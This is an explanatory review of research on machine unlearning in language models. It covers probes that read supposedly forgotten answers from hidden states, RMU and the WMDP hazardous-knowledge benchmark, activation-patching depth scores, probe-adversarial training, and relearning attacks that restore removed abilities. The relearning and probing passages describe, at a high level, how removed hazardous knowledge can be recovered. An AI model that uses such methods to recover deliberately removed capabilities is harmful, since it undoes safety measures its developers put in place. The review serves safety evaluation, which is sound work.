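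Information in this sense is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost surely give a standard transformer different hidden states at the last token, both with random starting weights and after any finite number of training steps. In the proof, the squared distance between the two hidden states is a function of the weights, smooth enough that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a negligible set of weights. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights separates the two texts. The last hidden state therefore identifies the question. If each question has one correct answer, the hidden state also determines the answer, even in a network with random weights. A better measure for unlearning is how easily somebody can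 read the answer out, compared with a model that never trained on the fact.

### Whether such directions exist

In a ten-class image classifier with 512 features, at least 503 independent directions have no effect on the probabilities. The language model GPT-2 has 768 hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a direction that leaves all its probabilities unchanged would have to satisfy 50,256 equations in 768 unknowns. Normally only the zero vector does, so anyone with the head's weights and every exact score can calculate the final hidden state. The theorem's extreme case of ε = 0 therefore hardly ever arises at the last layer when the scores are complete and exact.

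However, according to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), GPT-2's head has about a dozen directions with almost no effect on the scores, and certain neurons write almost exclusively to them. Cancedda called the 5% of directions that the head amplifies least the "dark space". According to *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026), the hidden state of the token that marks the beginning of a text lies almost entirely in this space.

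A large enough component in these directions still affects the predictions, because the model normalises the final hidden state before applying the head. If a hidden state has length 10 and unlearning adds a component of length 10 at right angles to it, the total length becomes 14.1. Normalising then shrinks the original component by 29%, which flattens the predictions.

The directions that the head amplifies least can also matter a lot for the prediction. Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state in the bottom 5% of directions with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length. The scores moved less than under random changes, but the predicted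 probabilities changed several times as much on average. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the difference between the scores for "cup" and "glass" can reverse the prediction, while large changes in the scores of implausible tokens have almost no effect. The bottom directions carry much of the difference between the leading candidates. A correct answer and a plausible wrong one are often both leading candidates, so a forgotten fact that remains in these directions may still affect the output. The effect varied widely, though, and the bottom directions changed the prediction more than random ones did in only 47% to 68% of documents.

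Sampled text reveals much less than scores do. Someone who always takes the most probable token can't see any change that leaves the same token on top. Each random sample reveals a little more. In the numerical example, 64 samples of the token reveal at most 0.08 bits about S, but a thousand could reveal up to 1.3 bits, close to the 1.66 bits in the hidden state.

A large vocabulary does not prevent leakage from earlier layers, because the nonlinear layers between their hidden states and the scores can discard or overwrite information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists experiments in which probes recovered sentence structure from hidden states, as well as the correct answer when the model had produced a false one. The theorem covers only the final layer, so the case for leakage from earlier layers depends on experiments.

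### Probes that write answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure leakage with generative probes, which produce text instead of choosing among a few labels. For each layer of an unlearned model, the procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the model and make a copy of its head.
2. Train the copy on 80% of the forget set's questions to predict the tokens of the answers from that layer's hidden states.
3. Let it answer the other 20% of the questions and score the answers.

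On TOFU, with a Llama model of about a billion parameters, almost every method leaked more through the probes than through the output. On MUSE's news passages, the probes reproduced a good deal of text at several layers, even after methods that had cut verbatim recall at the output to nearly zero. On factual questions about the news, probes in the final layers beat the model's own output after every existing method tested. These methods had not succeeded at the output either, where they scored between 38.7 and 53.4 on these questions, against 63.7 for the original model.

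One MUSE question is about the year in which Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, which trains the model to avoid the answers it should forget, the model answered 2004, but a probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

These results show that a trained probe can produce the answers, but not that the answers were left over from the original training. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not run the probes on a model that had never trained on the forget set. Such a model might also score well, because the probe trains on 320 of TOFU's 400 forget questions, and all 400 concern just 20 authors. Unless all the questions about an author are kept on the same side of the train-test split, a probe can learn the author's country or genre from one question and use it to answer another. The probe is also large relative to its training data. For the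 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 used on MUSE, it has about 131 million weights and trains on 80 factual questions. It is tested on the other 20, so each question accounts for five points of the score.

### Unlearning that acts on hidden states

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is the best-known method with an objective on hidden states. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the benchmark, at first under the name CUT. Its loss applies to one layer and has two parts:

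- On hazardous text, the squared distance between the hidden state and a target.
- On ordinary text, the squared distance from the original model's hidden state.

In CUT, the target is the original hidden state plus a fixed multiple of a "novice" vector. Li and colleagues computed this vector by taking the hidden state for "You are a novice at [topic]" and subtracting the one for "You are an expert at [topic]". RMU pushes the hidden states in a random direction instead.

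CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, so the researchers concluded that CUT does more than hide the knowledge.

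The method's design weakens that conclusion. Adding the same vector to the hidden state of every hazardous text leaves the differences between those texts unchanged, so if a model met CUT's target exactly, a linear probe could still read everything at the target layer that it could before. Li and colleagues also updated only the target layer and the two before it, so the hidden states in earlier layers are the same as the original model's. A probe that fails on those earlier layers would also fail on the original model, which can answer the questions, so its failure is not evidence of forgetting.

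Reisizadeh and colleagues got a different result with generative probes, which write free answers. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, at 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO. Yet RMU was substantially more vulnerable than the others to the generative probes. Multiple choice requires the model to rank four options, and an unlearning method can disturb that ranking while leaving much of the answer readable by a probe. The missing control matters here too, because a probe trained on many biology answers can earn partial credit just by using the right vocabulary.

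### Patching in hidden states from a retrained model

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, provide the control for TOFU. Their test trains nothing. It inserts one model's hidden states into another model and measures how well the second can still predict the answer:

1. Give the original model a forget question with its answer, and record the log-probability of the answer's key tokens.
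2. At one layer, replace the hidden states that predict those tokens with the retrained model's. Let the original model's remaining layers finish the calculation, and record how far the log-probability drops. Call the drop Δ₁.
3. Repeat with the unlearned model's hidden states to get Δ₂.
4. Divide Δ₂ by Δ₁ and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Average over all layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05, with Δ₁ as the weight.

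The resulting unlearning depth score is 0 if the unlearned model's hidden states are as useful as the original's, and 1 if they are no more useful than the retrained model's. For one forgotten answer, "historical fiction", the drop at layer 13 was 0.299 for the unlearned model and 1.299 for the retrained model, a ratio of 0.23.

To check the score, Lee, Kim and Jo applied it to models that had trained on half of the forget set. Llama models of three sizes scored between 0.455 and 0.496. They also scored 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that had not. The score ranked a random pair, one from each group, correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for a measure based on CKA.

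The table gives the score for one version of each method, along with a combined membership score, where 1 means that output attacks do as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained model. AltPO trains the model to give plausible false answers, UNDIAL trains it on altered copies of its own predictions, IdkNLL trains it to answer "I don't know", and GradDiff works like NegGrad+.

| Method | Depth score | Membership score |
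|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.871 | 0.091 |
| AltPO | 0.816 | 0.952 |
| SimNPO | 0.739 | 0.816 |
| RMU | 0.667 | 0.711 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| GradDiff | 0.515 | 0.789 |
| IdkNLL | 0.251 | 0.000 |

RMU acts directly on hidden states but removes less than AltPO and SimNPO, whose losses use only outputs. An objective on hidden states is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. UNDIAL's hidden states appear thoroughly cleaned while its outputs reveal the forget set, which is the opposite of the problem that concerns most of this research.

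The depth of unlearning also varies within a model. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while names, titles and other facts scored below 0.05. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts a "yes" but is unrelated to a person's name, so only the output changes for names.

The score depends on whether the original model can use the inserted hidden states. If unlearning has moved them into an unfamiliar region, the original model's later layers may fail even though the fact is still there in another form. RMU moves hidden states this way, so its score of 0.667 may overstate what it removed. Because the score is capped at 1, excessive unlearning can also get a perfect score. Where no retrained model exists, Lee, Kim and Jo use Δ₂ alone, which ranked 150 unlearned models in nearly the same order as the full score but has no fixed value for "as good as retraining".

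### Training against the probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), makes generative probes part of the unlearning. It minimises

(forget loss) + α × (retain loss) − β × (average loss of the best probes),

where NPO supplies the forget loss. The probes train to predict the forgotten text from the hidden states of four chosen layers. The model trains to make even the best probes fail, while the retain loss protects its other abilities. The contest resembles the one in SURE, but here the adversary has to reproduce the forgotten content.

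The table shows the results on TOFU. The first three columns give the percentage of forgotten answers that the model still gets right, according to a second model that checks whether one statement implies another. "64 samples" means the model has 64 attempts at each question. The last column uses the same check on retained questions.

| Model | One answer | 64 samples | After relearning | Retained questions |
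|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 84.3 | – | 30.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 75.9 | 20.4 | 29.6 |
| RMU | 17.4 | 96.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 76.4 | 22.4 | 32.2 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 34.7 |

PARS does best on a single answer and on 64 samples and ties with NPO after relearning, but the gains are modest and much smaller than those in the paper's introduction. The introduction reports perfect forgetting on a single answer and a reduction of 82.7% on 64 samples, whereas the figures in the table for 64 samples amount to a reduction of 13%. PARS has a clearer advantage after relearning on MUSE, where verbatim recall returned to 26.8 with PARS and to 41.3 with SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. For factual questions the figures were 45.3 and 50.1. PARS added about two hours to runs that took one or two hours with NPO, and it used 15% to 50% more memory.

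The membership results are worrying. Reisizadeh and colleagues use a score that is low when the model assigns very low probability to parts of a text, and they count a lower score as better. The original model scored −1.8, the other methods between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. We can't tell what the right value is without a retrained model's score, but forgotten text with a score that far from the rest should be easy to identify.

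The probe loss may have a similar weakness, because it has no upper limit. A model can raise it above the level expected from ignorance by making the hidden states point away from the right answer. Something like this happens after ordinary unlearning. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), a readout of the middle layers chose between the correct answer and a random alternative. After unlearning with a gradient-difference loss, the readout was right only about 20% of the time in some layers, compared with 50% by chance, so reversing its choices there would give the right answer about 80% of the time.

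### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025, ICML 2026), Xu, Yue and colleagues study whether further training can undo unlearning. They distinguish four outcomes by whether the forgotten ability comes back and whether the model's other abilities collapse. The ideal is permanent forgetting with no other damage.

They compare each model's hidden states with the original's using CKA, the cosine between the two models' first principal components, and the mean PCA distance. For the last, they project each layer's hidden states onto the original model's two main directions and average how far the layers have moved. They also track Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the predictions are to each weight.

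After a single deletion request, gradient ascent lowered the forget-set accuracy of Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 78.9% to between 58% and 65%. CKA with the original model stayed close to 1 in every layer, and brief training on the forget set restored most of the accuracy. The table shows the results after 100 consecutive requests at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned (%) | Forget accuracy, relearned (%) | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, relearned |
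|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy before relearning barely indicates the difference between the second and third rows, but the PCA distance is more than ten times as large in the third. Xu and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which small changes to the weights near the output can ruin the predictions but leave the earlier hidden states usable, while larger changes in many layers compound until nothing usable is left. In the third row, accuracy on retained data was also only 1.8% after relearning, so the model had stopped working rather than forgotten selectively.

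Xu and colleagues always compare with the original model because they consider retraining a language model too expensive. Recovery to 80% therefore shows that the forgotten ability is easy to restore, but a model that had never trained on the forget set might also learn it quickly from the same examples. In their one apparent success, a method that updates only selected weights left forget accuracy at 46.9% or lower after relearning. However, the relearning used only retained or unrelated data, and unlearning had also lowered accuracy on the retain set by 10 to 14 points.

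### The same outputs from a fresh network

All these methods start from the original weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much this matters by keeping the target outputs the same and changing the starting point. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and a second, the retrained model, on English alone. They then trained two students to match the retrained model's probabilities on both languages, using KL divergence as the loss. One student began as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights. The divergence came close to zero for both students.

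When both students then trained on Korean, the copy of the bilingual model learned it much faster than the retrained model did. The student with random weights learned at nearly the same speed as the retrained model. The result was the same when the ability to be removed was multiplication and division, and at every learning rate tested.

Matching outputs is not enough to cause the problem, because it worked for the fresh network, which could learn about Korean only through the outputs of a model that had never trained on it. The copy already contained knowledge of Korean, and once its outputs matched, the loss did nothing to remove what was left. In ImageNet classifiers, too, retraining the last five layers from scratch (EU-5) left less information about the forgotten classes than training the original layers further (CF-5).

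In practice there is no retrained model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method and then trained a new network on the unlearned model's outputs. This student network kept the wanted behaviour and relearned the forgotten ability much more slowly than the unlearned model, its teacher. When the teacher was worse, the student was less resistant to relearning. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations. A teacher unlearned with a method that makes predictions uniform had 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more resistant.

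Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tested a compromise called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ and then repairs the model by training it on the undamaged version's outputs. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβ × (random weights),

where α sets the amount of damage and β the scale of the noise. More damage gives more resistance to relearning but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a retrained model and used 60% to 80% of the computation. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, it made relearning harder but lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model on too little text, about 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining.

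Later work suggests that unlearning can resist relearning even when it starts from the original weights. In 50 unlearning runs in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), further training could usually undo only the forgetting that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Moving far from the original weights does not ensure resistance, since random damage also moves them far. *Distance Is Not Enough* predicts resistance to relearning better by measuring whether unlearning changed the weights that matter for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) made RMU more resistant by adding a loss on the minor components of the hidden states, the directions along which they vary least.

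The failure thus seems to occur only when the original weights contain the forgotten content and the objective can be met without removing it. Using a fresh network avoids the first condition, while changing the objective has so far had partial success in addressing the second.

Lee, Foote and colleagues measured how fast the students relearned but did not examine what the students' hidden states contained. Patching those states into the original model would be a poor way to check, because a fresh network has its own coordinates, which the original model could not process correctly. Generative probes would work, with the retrained model as the control.
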